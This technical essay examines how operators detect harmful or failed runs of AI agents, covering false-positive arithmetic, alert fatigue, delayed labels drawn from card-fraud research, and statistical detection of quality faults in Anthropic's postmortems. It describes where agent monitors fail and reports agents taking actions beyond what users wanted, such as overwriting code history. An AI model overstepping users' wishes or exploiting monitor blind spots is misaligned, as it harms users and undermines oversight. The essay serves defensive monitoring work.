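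Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. If a monitor flags none of N harmless test runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/N. Establishing a rate of nine in a million would therefore take about 330,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. Overall accuracy doesn't help, because a monitor that never flags anything correctly classifies about 99.999% of the runs considered here.

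When reviewers can't read every alert, a less sensitive monitor can help them find more harmful runs. If they can read 100 runs a day and pick them at random from the 1,009 flagged, they find an average of 0.9 harmful runs a day. If a stricter threshold cuts the true-positive rate from 90% to 45% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the monitor flags an average of 4.5 harmful and 100 harmless runs a day, and the same reviewers find about 4.3 of the harmful ones.

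These calculations assume one monitor that gives one verdict on each run. The result changes considerably if the operator waits for a second flag before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Suppose that one account in 100,000 misuses the agent in every run, and that the monitor examines two runs from each account. If its errors are independent, it has an 81% chance of flagging both runs of a misusing account and a one-in-a-million chance of flagging both runs of a harmless account. About 89% of the accounts with two flags are then misusing the agent. But a harmless customer whose work triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another, and misuse continues while the operator waits.

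Combining weak evidence has worked in at least one large firm. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) trained a model to combine the alerts of existing security tools at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model detected all 592 attacks with only two false positives. Since it works on alerts, it can't detect an attack that triggers no alerts.

### What monitors of agents achieve

Most agent monitors tested in 2026 have false-positive rates far above 0.1%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on 165 runs of customer-service agents, of which 144 had failed, and their precision was 97% to 99%. One detector caught 63.2% of failures and flagged 10% of successful runs. The same detector would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, as might happen in real use, and 6% if 1% failed.

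AUROC, another common score, also hides this problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for a detector of agents that an attacker has taken over. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, this detector had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks, and 0.4% when 0.1% were.

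The detector's precision also depended on the kind of harmless run. At the 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. A company whose customers use agents to test their own security should expect precision closer to the lower figure.

Published false-alarm figures also use different denominators. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from common safety monitors concerned safe runs. It calls this a false-positive rate, but the denominator is all alarms rather than all safe runs, so the figure would rise if harmful runs were rarer than in the test data. By contrast, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a result in which monitors that check recorded actions against formal rules flagged 29.3%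 of harmless runs.

Anthropic reports a much lower rate for Claude Code, its coding agent. In its "auto mode", a language model decides whether risky actions may go ahead without the user's approval, and a second, slower check reviews whatever the first one flags. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, after both checks, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. In a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%.

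With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It may also be higher, because the 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged later, and so leave out any that nobody noticed.

The next table applies the measured rates to the million-run example's base rate of one in 100,000. This comparison is harsh on the failure detector, because the ordinary failures it looks for are far more common.

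| Monitor | Unit it judges | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Harmless units flagged per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure detector in *Structural Baselines* | Run | 63% | 10% | 16,000 |
| A detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide*, at its own threshold | Run | 85% | 22% | 26,000 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Tool call | 83% | 0.4% | 480 |
| Monitor in the million-run example | Run | 90% | 0.1% | 110 |

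The second column matters because a run contains many tool calls. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call would produce at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless 50-call runs. Axelsson had already identified the choice of unit as an unsolved problem in intrusion detection.

At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents this as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, mistaken blocks alone would produce the same share in sessions of about 26 calls, so the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

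Lower false-positive rates are possible. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of runs, with a false-positive rate below about 1 in 10,000 at that severity level. The alerts alone are not enough to determine what the monitor missed.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument, applied to agents

Intrusion detection had a similar gap between tests and use. In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors based on machine learning while network operators used hardly any. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, but an anomaly detector has the harder task of recognising attacks it has never seen.

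Part of their explanation was that normal network traffic varies enormously, so a detector constantly encounters harmless events it has never seen. Agent logs are at least as varied. Wang and colleagues point out that the messages and retrieved text in these logs are largely unstructured because they depend on the task. A new model version can also change the behaviour of every run on the same day.

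However, unlike most network traffic, an agent's log contains the agent's instructions. An order for 400 chairs is unusual for the purchasing agent, but not when its instructions are to furnish a new building. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Adding the users' messages reduced those false alarms.

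Sommer and Paxson also stressed the consequences of errors. A bookshop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, but a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. With agents, the consequences of a false alarm depend on what the operator does next. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

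Suspending an account or opening an investigation burdens the user far more than a retry does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flag many users whose harmful request the agent was about to refuse anyway. These flags aren't exactly wrong, since the requests were harmful, but reviewers spend time on runs that would have caused no harm. The flags would still be useful to an operator that counts attempts per account.

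The hardest objection for Denning's hypothesis to answer is that "unusual" does not mean "harmful". A new office's first order is unusual but harmless, while thirty orders just below the approval limit may be harmful even if each looks ordinary. Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between a statistical anomaly and a report that an operator can act on, and pointed out that one organisation may allow what another forbids.

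Language-model monitors can compare an action with what the user asked for, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

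Agent logs can also include the agent's written reasoning, which has no equivalent in network traffic, but Anthropic deliberately withholds it from this classifier. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it, and that claim could mislead the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at recognising actions that overstepped the user's wishes. Reasoning can still expose a harmful aim behind harmless-looking actions, so Anthropic regards a monitor that reads it as a complement to this classifier. An operator that wants both kinds of monitor should store the reasoning in a separate field to control which monitors receive it.

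Sommer and Paxson's last complaint was that researchers often tested on artificial traffic that was a decade old. The best-known tests came from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Axelsson had noticed a weakness in them ten years earlier. The testers added new kinds of attack for the final evaluation but apparently kept the same harmless background traffic. Detection rates fell sharply on the new attacks. False alarms did not rise, and Axelsson suspected this was because the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless traffic.

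Artificial data can also make agent monitors look more accurate than they are. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of a system, but 17% of the real actions that overstepped. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the difference isn't purely an effect of artificial data. But anyone who had only the artificial set would have expected a miss rate about a third as high. Neither set includes people who know about a monitor and change their behaviour to avoid it, which would make detection even harder.

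### Alert fatigue

A reviewer who sees false alarms all day may stop taking any alarm seriously. Axelsson had no experiments with security staff to draw on, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. By that standard, few of the monitors described above would keep their reviewers' trust at realistic base rates.

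Later experiments support the concern. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), some participants trained on simulated alarms of which 52% were real, and others on alarms of which only 12% were real. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on mostly false alarms recognised fewer of the real attacks and mistook more harmless events for attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 2,303 security staff, 51% of whom felt their team was overloaded. The survey is weaker evidence because it relies on self-reports and doesn't show that overloaded teams miss more attacks.

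The largest experiment with agents concerns permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks its user to approve an action. These prompts resemble alarms with very low precision. Claude Code's users approve 97% of them, which could mean that users have stopped reading them or that the actions are fine. To find out, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

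Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, so the result suited its plans. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. They may have grown tired or bored as well as used to the prompts, so repetition may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Users evidently pay attention to some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. These plans come up less often and require a more substantial decision.

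The design of detection rules also affects the workload. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studied rules at security operations centres, the teams that monitor company networks. Rules caused significantly more work if they relied on an indirect sign of an attack, did not limit repeated alerts, or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that matched a general characteristic also caused more work, though their designers expected them to catch more attacks. One centre used the findings to reduce its workload while keeping its coverage.

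For the purchasing agent, a rule that flags every order to a new supplier relies on an indirect sign of fraud. A more direct rule flags an order only if the new supplier shares a bank account with one the firm has already blocked, though it will miss a fraudster with a new account. The operator can also show reviewers one alert per supplier and suppress the repeats. The log should still record the suppressed alerts, because 30 repeats from one account may be the pattern the operator is looking for.

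## Payment-card fraud: learning from labels that arrive late

Operators use reviewers' verdicts to settle alerts, train the next version of a monitor and measure how well the current one performs. Machine-learning researchers call a confirmed verdict on a case its label. Many labels arrive weeks after the event, when both normal and harmful behaviour may have changed. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in payment-card fraud. Between 2015 and 2018, a group from universities in Brussels and Milan and the payment company Worldline published a series of experiments on real transactions.

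### Quick verdicts and slow disputes

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a card-fraud detection system works. A payment first goes through automatic checks of details such as the PIN and balance, and then through fixed rules that block obvious fraud. After authorisation, a second set of rules and a trained classifier score the payment for risk. Investigators phone the cardholders about the riskiest payments and record each one as fraudulent or genuine. If they confirm a fraud, they block the card.

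These quick labels cover very few payments. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) assumes in its experiments that investigators check 100 of roughly 160,000 payments a day.

All the other labels depend on customers. Some notice a payment they didn't make and dispute it, but how soon depends on how often they read their statements, and the paperwork takes more time. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the company assumes it was genuine. The 2015 experiments set this period at seven days, though in practice it can be a month. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that the delay has an upper limit, because card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, the reversals of disputed payments.

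### Why the quick labels are a biased sample

Investigators check the payments that the classifier flags. About 0.2% of all payments in these studies were fraudulent, compared with more than half of the checked ones. A classifier trained only on checked payments therefore learns to separate fraud from genuine payments that look suspicious, but learns little about ordinary ones. In 2017, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that such a classifier gave fairly precise alerts but was by far the worst of those they tested at ranking all payments by risk.

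The bias also causes new versions of the classifier to miss the same kinds of fraud as earlier versions. If the classifier gives a new kind of fraud a low score, no label arrives quickly to correct the mistake.

Statisticians often correct a biased sample with importance weighting, which gives more weight to examples that were unlikely to enter the sample. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the quick labels, and alert precision fell. They explain that the payments that most resemble fraud are the most likely to enter this sample, so the correction gives the least weight to the most useful examples. When they instead drew the sample at random from payments above €500, the same correction worked.

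### Two classifiers instead of one pool

A simple way to use both kinds of label is to put them into one training set. With the settings of the 2015 experiments, this set contains about 2.6 million payments with late labels, from 16 days, and only 700 with quick labels, from the most recent seven days.

The training method makes the imbalance worse. The researchers used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Because fraud is so rare, they trained each tree on all the known frauds and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments. Investigators find about 300 false alarms in a week, but by these figures the average tree is trained on fewer than one of them, even though these are the examples that could help the classifier avoid repeating its mistakes.

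Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on the quick labels and another on the late ones, and averaged the two probabilities of fraud:

P(fraud) = ½ × P(fraud, from quick labels) + ½ × P(fraud, from late labels)

A payment that scores 0.9 on the first classifier and 0.5 on the second gets an average of 0.7. The 100 payments with the highest averages become the day's alerts. Each classifier retrains daily on the newest labels of its own kind.

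The tests used two sets of European card payments. One has 21.8 million payments from September 2013 to January 2014, of which 0.19% were fraudulent. The other has 7.6 million payments from 44 days in 2014, of which 0.22% were fraudulent. The table gives the average precision of the 100 daily alerts.

| Training | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both kinds, pooled | 56.3% | 55.9% |
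| Quick labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Two classifiers, averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Pooling the quick and late labels did worse than discarding the late ones. Keeping them separate gave investigators about 13 more real frauds per 100 alerts in the first dataset and 10 more in the second, with no extra staff. In a variant that trained a separate classifier on each day of late labels, separating the quick labels more strictly raised precision by a similar amount, from 55.5% to 68.3% and from 51.6% to 63.4%.

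Precision varied a lot from day to day. The experiments also simplify the delay by releasing every late label after exactly seven days. The alert budget limits what better training can achieve. The first dataset has about 304 fraudulent payments a day, so 70 correct alerts catch 23% of them, and 100 correct alerts would catch only about a third.

### The arithmetic of delay

While an operator waits for a label, the agent keeps running. With R runs a day, a harmful share p and a label delay of D days, about R × p × D further harmful runs occur between the first harmful run and its verdict. For 100,000 runs a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and a delay of 30 days, that is

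100,000 × 0.00001 × 30 = 30 further harmful runs.

At a million runs a day the number would be 300, and at the original volume with a three-day delay it would be only 3. One verdict is rarely enough to train a monitor. If the operator needs 20 labelled examples at the original volume and delay, the twentieth harmful run happens around day 20 and its verdict arrives around day 50. About 50 harmful runs have occurred by then.

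The formula assumes that every label takes equally long to arrive. If the delays vary around the same average, the first label can arrive much sooner. For example, if there is one harmful run a day and delays follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long) with an average of 30 days, the operator has a slightly better than even chance of receiving a label within the first week. But the first labels will mostly concern harm that is easy to notice, so they too are a biased sample.

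Late labels can also distort tests on old data, because a researcher who trains a detector on last year's records can easily include labels that nobody had at the time. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) measured this effect in malware detection. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the detection rate appeared to be 91% with such labels, but it was 72% with only the labels available at each moment. Dated outcome entries, like those in the decision record described earlier, prevent this error.

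### When behaviour changes before the labels arrive

Late labels do more damage because behaviour changes. *DT-GOL* (2026), a paper on learning with delayed labels, describes the problem formally. If labels take L steps to arrive, a classifier at time t has been trained on data from time t − L but must classify data from time t.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues isolated this effect by comparing two classifiers. One was trained on all payments from the most recent week, as if investigators could label everything immediately, and the other was trained on payments at least a week old. The first detected fraud better, although both had about the same amount of data. In the 2015 study, precision dropped in December 2013, probably because people shop differently before Christmas.

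The same study created a sharper change by joining payments from October 2013 to payments from September 2014. Between the month before the join and the month after it, the pooled classifier's precision fell from 75.8% to 39.1%, while the precision of the pair of classifiers fell only from 78.8% to 59.4%. The quick labels helped the pair adapt because they already covered payments from the new period.

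A label delay matters more when behaviour changes quickly. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) divides the delay by the time a change takes to complete. At a ratio of 0.25, most labels still describe something close to current behaviour, but at a ratio of 2, the old pattern has disappeared before its labels arrive.

Replacing an agent's model is an abrupt change. Suppose an operator replaces the model every 21 days and labels take 30 days to arrive. The first label for each version then arrives nine days after that version is replaced, so no label can improve the monitoring of the version it describes. If each version lasts 60 days, the operator has no labels for it during the first 30 days, and on its last day has labels for only the first half of its runs.

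Such late verdicts still have some value, because the operator can compensate the customer and give the new version the same task to see whether the fault persists. But the operator has to match each verdict to the version that carried out the run. If it counts complaints by the date they arrive, it will attribute the old version's faults to the new one.

### Testing the remedies

The operator may be able to use an early proxy, an event that occurs soon after the decision and often accompanies harm. For the purchasing agent, this could be a manager cancelling an order within two days. Suppose managers cancel 60% of harmful orders and 2% of harmless ones. If one of 100,000 daily orders is harmful, they cancel about 2,000 harmless orders a day and an average of 0.6 harmful ones. The proxy is nearly useless for finding such a rare harm, though it could quickly reveal a fault that affects 1%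 of orders.

Using the classifier's own predictions in place of the missing labels is riskier. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) warns that this can expose a malware detector to poisoning, in which an attacker gradually trains it to accept harmful files. The practice is still tempting in malware detection because a final label can take from ten days to more than two years.

Operators can also look for drift in the unlabelled data, without waiting for the error rate to rise. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) does this with Belgian card payments from March to May 2015. For agents, a sudden change in the tools they call or the suppliers they choose would be a similar warning. It could mean that old labels no longer apply, but it wouldn't show which new runs are harmful.

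#### Random audits

Random audits remove the bias in the quick labels, because investigators no longer check only the payments the classifier ranks as riskiest. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought random audits impractical because they expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days, while 100 checks a day on the riskiest payments find 50 to 70 frauds a day.

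*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) treats the choice of what to check as a trade-off. Out of 100 daily checks, the company can reserve a few for exploration and use the rest on the highest scores. The paper cites earlier work in which random sampling was better at catching changes far from the cases a classifier is uncertain about.

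They also describe an easy way to get harmless examples by labeling random unchecked payments as genuine, which is wrong only about 0.2% of the time. The same method would work for agents, where harm is even rarer, but it can't find any harmful runs.

An audit shortens the delay only if the auditor can reach a verdict immediately. A cardholder can confirm by phone whether she made a payment, but an auditor who reads the order for eight chairs may still have to wait to learn whether they arrive. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) studies random audits whose results also arrive late, and asks when they justify letting a system approve payments without review.

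Deng first proves that a company can't draw any conclusion about today's risk from past evidence alone, however much it has. It also has to assume a limit on how fast risk can change. None of the payments its system approved today has a label yet, so everything the company knows is compatible with all of them being genuine and with all of them being fraudulent.

Deng therefore adds a penalty for the age of the evidence. The company may automate a group of payments only if

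U + L × age ≤ limit

where U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate from the audits, L is the largest daily rise in risk the company considers possible, and age is the average age of the audited payments in days. With a 30-day delay and seven days of audits, the average age is 33 days. Suppose that U is 1.5% and the limit is 2%. If risk can rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the total is 1.83% and the company may automate. If it can rise by 0.02 points, the total is 2.16% and people have to keep reviewing.

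The result depends heavily on L, which the audits can't supply. Deng simulated cases in which the true risk was slightly above the limit. With the correct L, the method wrongly allowed automation in at most 4.1% of trials, but when L was set to zero it did so in up to 99.96%.

Audits also take up the time of the reviewers they are meant to free. Deng simulated audits on a public dataset of online payments with a three-day delay. People had to review 27.0% of all payments when the company audited 5% of them, 23.2% when it audited 10%, and 37.6% when it audited 30%. The total was higher at 5% than at 10% because the evidence justified less automation. On a separate dataset, whose test period lasted only 24 hours, the evidence supported automation 25.4% of the time with no delay and 2.9% with a seven-hour delay.

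#### Weighting old labels

Most systems give recent labels more weight or drop the oldest ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attribute part of their gain to this, since averaging the two classifiers gives the few recent labels as much influence as the millions of old ones. But a label's age is only a rough guide to its relevance, because a payment from last December may be more useful for predicting fraud this December than one from October.

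In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train on the old labelled examples that most closely resemble the newest unlabelled ones. In their experiments, this recovered the accuracy of a system without delay. More elaborate methods that learned directly from the unlabelled data did no better than training on the late labels. But resemblance can't help when an action that was once safe becomes harmful but looks the same. For example, an order to supplier S-114 looks the same before and after a criminal takes over the supplier's bank account.

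#### Modelling the delay

An operator that knows how long labels usually take can estimate how many are still to come. If a quarter of complaints usually arrive within ten days, and the runs from ten days ago have drawn 5 so far, the final number will probably be around 20. Counting every run without a complaint yet as harmless would make that day's runs look four times safer than they are. The estimate is rough because 5 is a small count, and chance alone could put the final number anywhere from about 6 to 47.

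*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tests corrections of this kind on several data streams, including card payments. It also allows for different delays in harmful and harmless cases. Card fraud has this difference because a customer can report a fraud on any day, but a payment counts as genuine only after the whole waiting period.

#### Checking old cases again

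While a case waits for its label, the operator can rescore it each time labels from other cases improve the classifier. Awad and Sengar tested this with 15 classifiers on six artificial and six real data streams. Rescoring made up for the delay where behaviour was changing and had no effect where it was stable. They also tried oversampling, which adds extra examples of the rare class, often artificial ones. On real data, it added a statistically detectable benefit in only one setting. Oversampling can do harm when labels are late, because artificial frauds modelled on old ones train the classifier on an outdated pattern.

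For agents, checking again means running an improved monitor over stored transcripts, as Anthropic did with its contractor chats. This can reveal past harm before anyone complains.

### Agent errors that nobody reports

Most of these methods rely on the label arriving eventually. A cardholder who sees money missing has a good reason to report it, because the bank may refund it. Many agent errors have no victim who notices the loss. If the purchasing agent pays $240 a chair when a $205 chair would have arrived just as soon, the manager gets her chairs and never learns of the cheaper offer. When someone misuses an agent, for example to run a click farm, the person who knows about the harm may be the one who wanted it, and that person won't report it.

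Treating undisputed cases as harmless then produces false labels. If customers report 10% of harmful runs, then of 30 harmful runs in a month, three eventually receive the correct label and 27 enter the training data as harmless. The monitor learns to ignore runs like these, and if it flags any of the 27 anyway, the operator counts a false alarm. Neither waiting longer nor modelling the delay corrects these labels, because both account only for complaints that will eventually arrive.

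Even fraud teams sometimes lack most of their labels. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a case in which the labels were only about 10% complete. Its method looks for connections between suspicious events instead of using labels, but it works only for large-scale abuse.

Agent operators may also have far fewer examples to learn from. The late labels in the 2015 experiments included nearly 4,900 frauds from 16 days. An operator with one harmful run a day would need more than 13 years to collect that many, even if someone reported every one.

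However, a transcript contains much more information than the 51 values that described each card payment in these experiments. If an agent claims an approval that no manager gave, a reviewer can discover this the same day by comparing the transcript with the approval log, without waiting for a complaint. For harm that depends on later events, such as a supplier never delivering, the operator has to ask someone who can see the outcome. It could ask the managers responsible for a random sample of orders whether the goods arrived and matched what they wanted.

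## Anthropic's response-quality faults: detecting a change in a rate

An operator can notice that failures have become more common without judging every run correctly. Anthropic has published two accounts of faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers for weeks. Both times, user complaints prompted the investigation because the company's own tests had missed the faults.

### Three infrastructure faults in August 2025

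Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first fault to 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming million-token context window. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misdirected many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling it out to all platforms by 18 September.

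The other two faults came from software changes on 25 and 26 August. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips made the models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. A change to the code that picks each token exposed an old compiler bug, which sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic reversed this change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. The postmortem doesn't give the share of requests affected by either fault.

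About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many users, because someone who sends 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

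Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the task still ends well. The results were also noisy. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

Privacy rules slowed the search further. They limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce. These rules interfere less with counting, because a program can count automatic flags per server without showing anyone a conversation, if the log contains both the flag and the server.

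### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products.

| Change | Period | Effect | Why tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | Tests showed only slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits |
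| Deleting old reasoning once when a user returns after an hour's pause | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had acted | The bug needed a long pause, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Weeks of tests showed no loss; a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

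In the first change, Anthropic deliberately traded quality for speed. It does not report what share of requests any of the three changes affected, either at first or at the worst point, and it mentions no privacy rules that limited the search. It credits the users who sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

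Operators notice failures much faster when the software reports an error, because a poor answer looks like any other until someone judges it. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to many Claude models began to return errors at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic announced an investigation six minutes later (Claude Status, *Elevated errors across many models*, 2026).

### Why false alarms don't hide a change

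An automatic monitor can provide such judgements, and it can be useful even if it is often wrong. Let p be the share of runs that fail, and let t and f again be the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates. Adding the correct flags to the false alarms gives

flagged rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

In the purchasing example (p = 2%, t = 80%, f = 5%), the flagged rate is 6.5% and most of the flags are wrong, so a single flag is weak evidence of a failure. But rewriting the formula as f + p × (t − f) shows that the false alarms mostly add a constant background. When the failure rate rises by one percentage point, the flagged rate rises by 0.75 points.

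Now suppose that a fault hits 0.8% of requests, as in August 2025, and makes half of them fail. (Anthropic hasn't published how often the misdirected requests failed, so the half is an assumption.) If each request is one run, the overall failure rate rises from 2% to

0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 50% = 2.38%

and the flagged rate rises from 6.5% to 6.79%.

This reasoning depends on t and f staying the same. If the false-positive rate drifts from 5% to 5.3%, perhaps because a new model writes longer answers, the flagged rate rises by the same amount even with no additional failures. Reviewers therefore have to read a sample of flagged runs from before and after the rise to check whether more of the newer ones are real failures.

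The formula also works in reverse. If the operator knows t and f, it can estimate the failure rate:

p = (flagged rate − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The judge's uncorrected score overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

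Estimating the failure rate is harder than detecting a change in it. If reviewers measure f on 1,000 harmless runs, sampling error alone makes an estimated failure rate of 2% uncertain by about 1.8 percentage points in either direction. To detect a change, the operator doesn't need to know t or f, as long as both stay constant.

The monitor must flag failures noticeably more often than successes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that the correction becomes unstable when t and f are close together, because it divides by their difference. If they are equal, the flagged rate stays the same however many runs fail. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents in real use that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one part of the data it flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the failure rate there.

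### How many runs a comparison needs

Rates also move by chance, so the operator needs enough runs to distinguish a fault from luck. A common standard is to accept a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed (5% significance) and to detect a real change of the expected size 80% of the time (80% power). To compare rates p₁ and p₂ from two periods, the number of runs needed in each is roughly

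n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 follows from the chosen significance and power. For a rise from 2% to 2.38%, this gives about 23,000 runs in each period. The next table adds the share of affected requests in the worst hour, and a comparison between the faulty group of servers (the "pool") and the others. In each case, the fault again makes half of the affected requests fail.

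| Comparison | Runs per group if every failure is known | Runs per group with the monitor's flags only |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, 0.8% of requests affected | 23,000 | 117,000 |
| Before and after, 16% affected | 140 | 400 |
| Faulty server pool against the others | 10 | 19 |

The number of runs needed to detect a change in a rate grows with the inverse square of the difference, so diluting a fault among healthy runs greatly increases that number. The operator can avoid the dilution if the log names the server pool. The faulty pool handles one request in 125, so collecting ten of its runs takes about 1,250 runs overall, compared with the 23,000 needed in each period without that field.

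The approximation is rough for a group of ten, but an exact calculation supports the conclusion. If the operator investigates any pool where at least two of ten runs fail, they will investigate a healthy pool 1.6% of the time and the faulty one 99% of the time.

All these figures assume the runs are independent. Sticky routing and users who keep asking about the same hard problem both break this assumption. If each session contributes ten requests whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the operator needs 1.9 times as many requests. For the same reason, ten failures in ten different accounts are much stronger evidence of a faulty server than ten failures in one conversation. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends analysing whole interaction histories, because earlier answers influence what users ask next.

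The same arithmetic helps explain why evaluations miss small losses. If a change to the instructions lowered the pass rate on a test from 80% to 77%, Anthropic would need about 2,900 tasks for each version to detect the drop reliably. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, because task difficulty would no longer differ between the groups.

### Testing many fields

An operator usually doesn't know in advance which field matters. If the log has ten contextual fields with 20 possible values each, there are 200 groups to test. Because of the multiple comparisons problem, about ten of them would raise an alarm at 5% significance even if nothing were wrong.

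The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here gives 0.025%. The operator then needs four failures in ten runs instead of two. A healthy pool reaches four failures only 0.003% of the time, while the faulty one does so 83% of the time. The correction reduces detection only slightly here because the fault is so severe within its pool.

Some faults appear only when two conditions coincide. The compiler bug of August 2025 gave completely wrong results only with certain combinations of model configuration and batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Checking every pair of values across ten fields with 20 values each takes 18,000 tests. With that many tests, the threshold rises to five failures in ten runs, and the chance of catching a fault that makes half of the affected runs fail drops to 62%.

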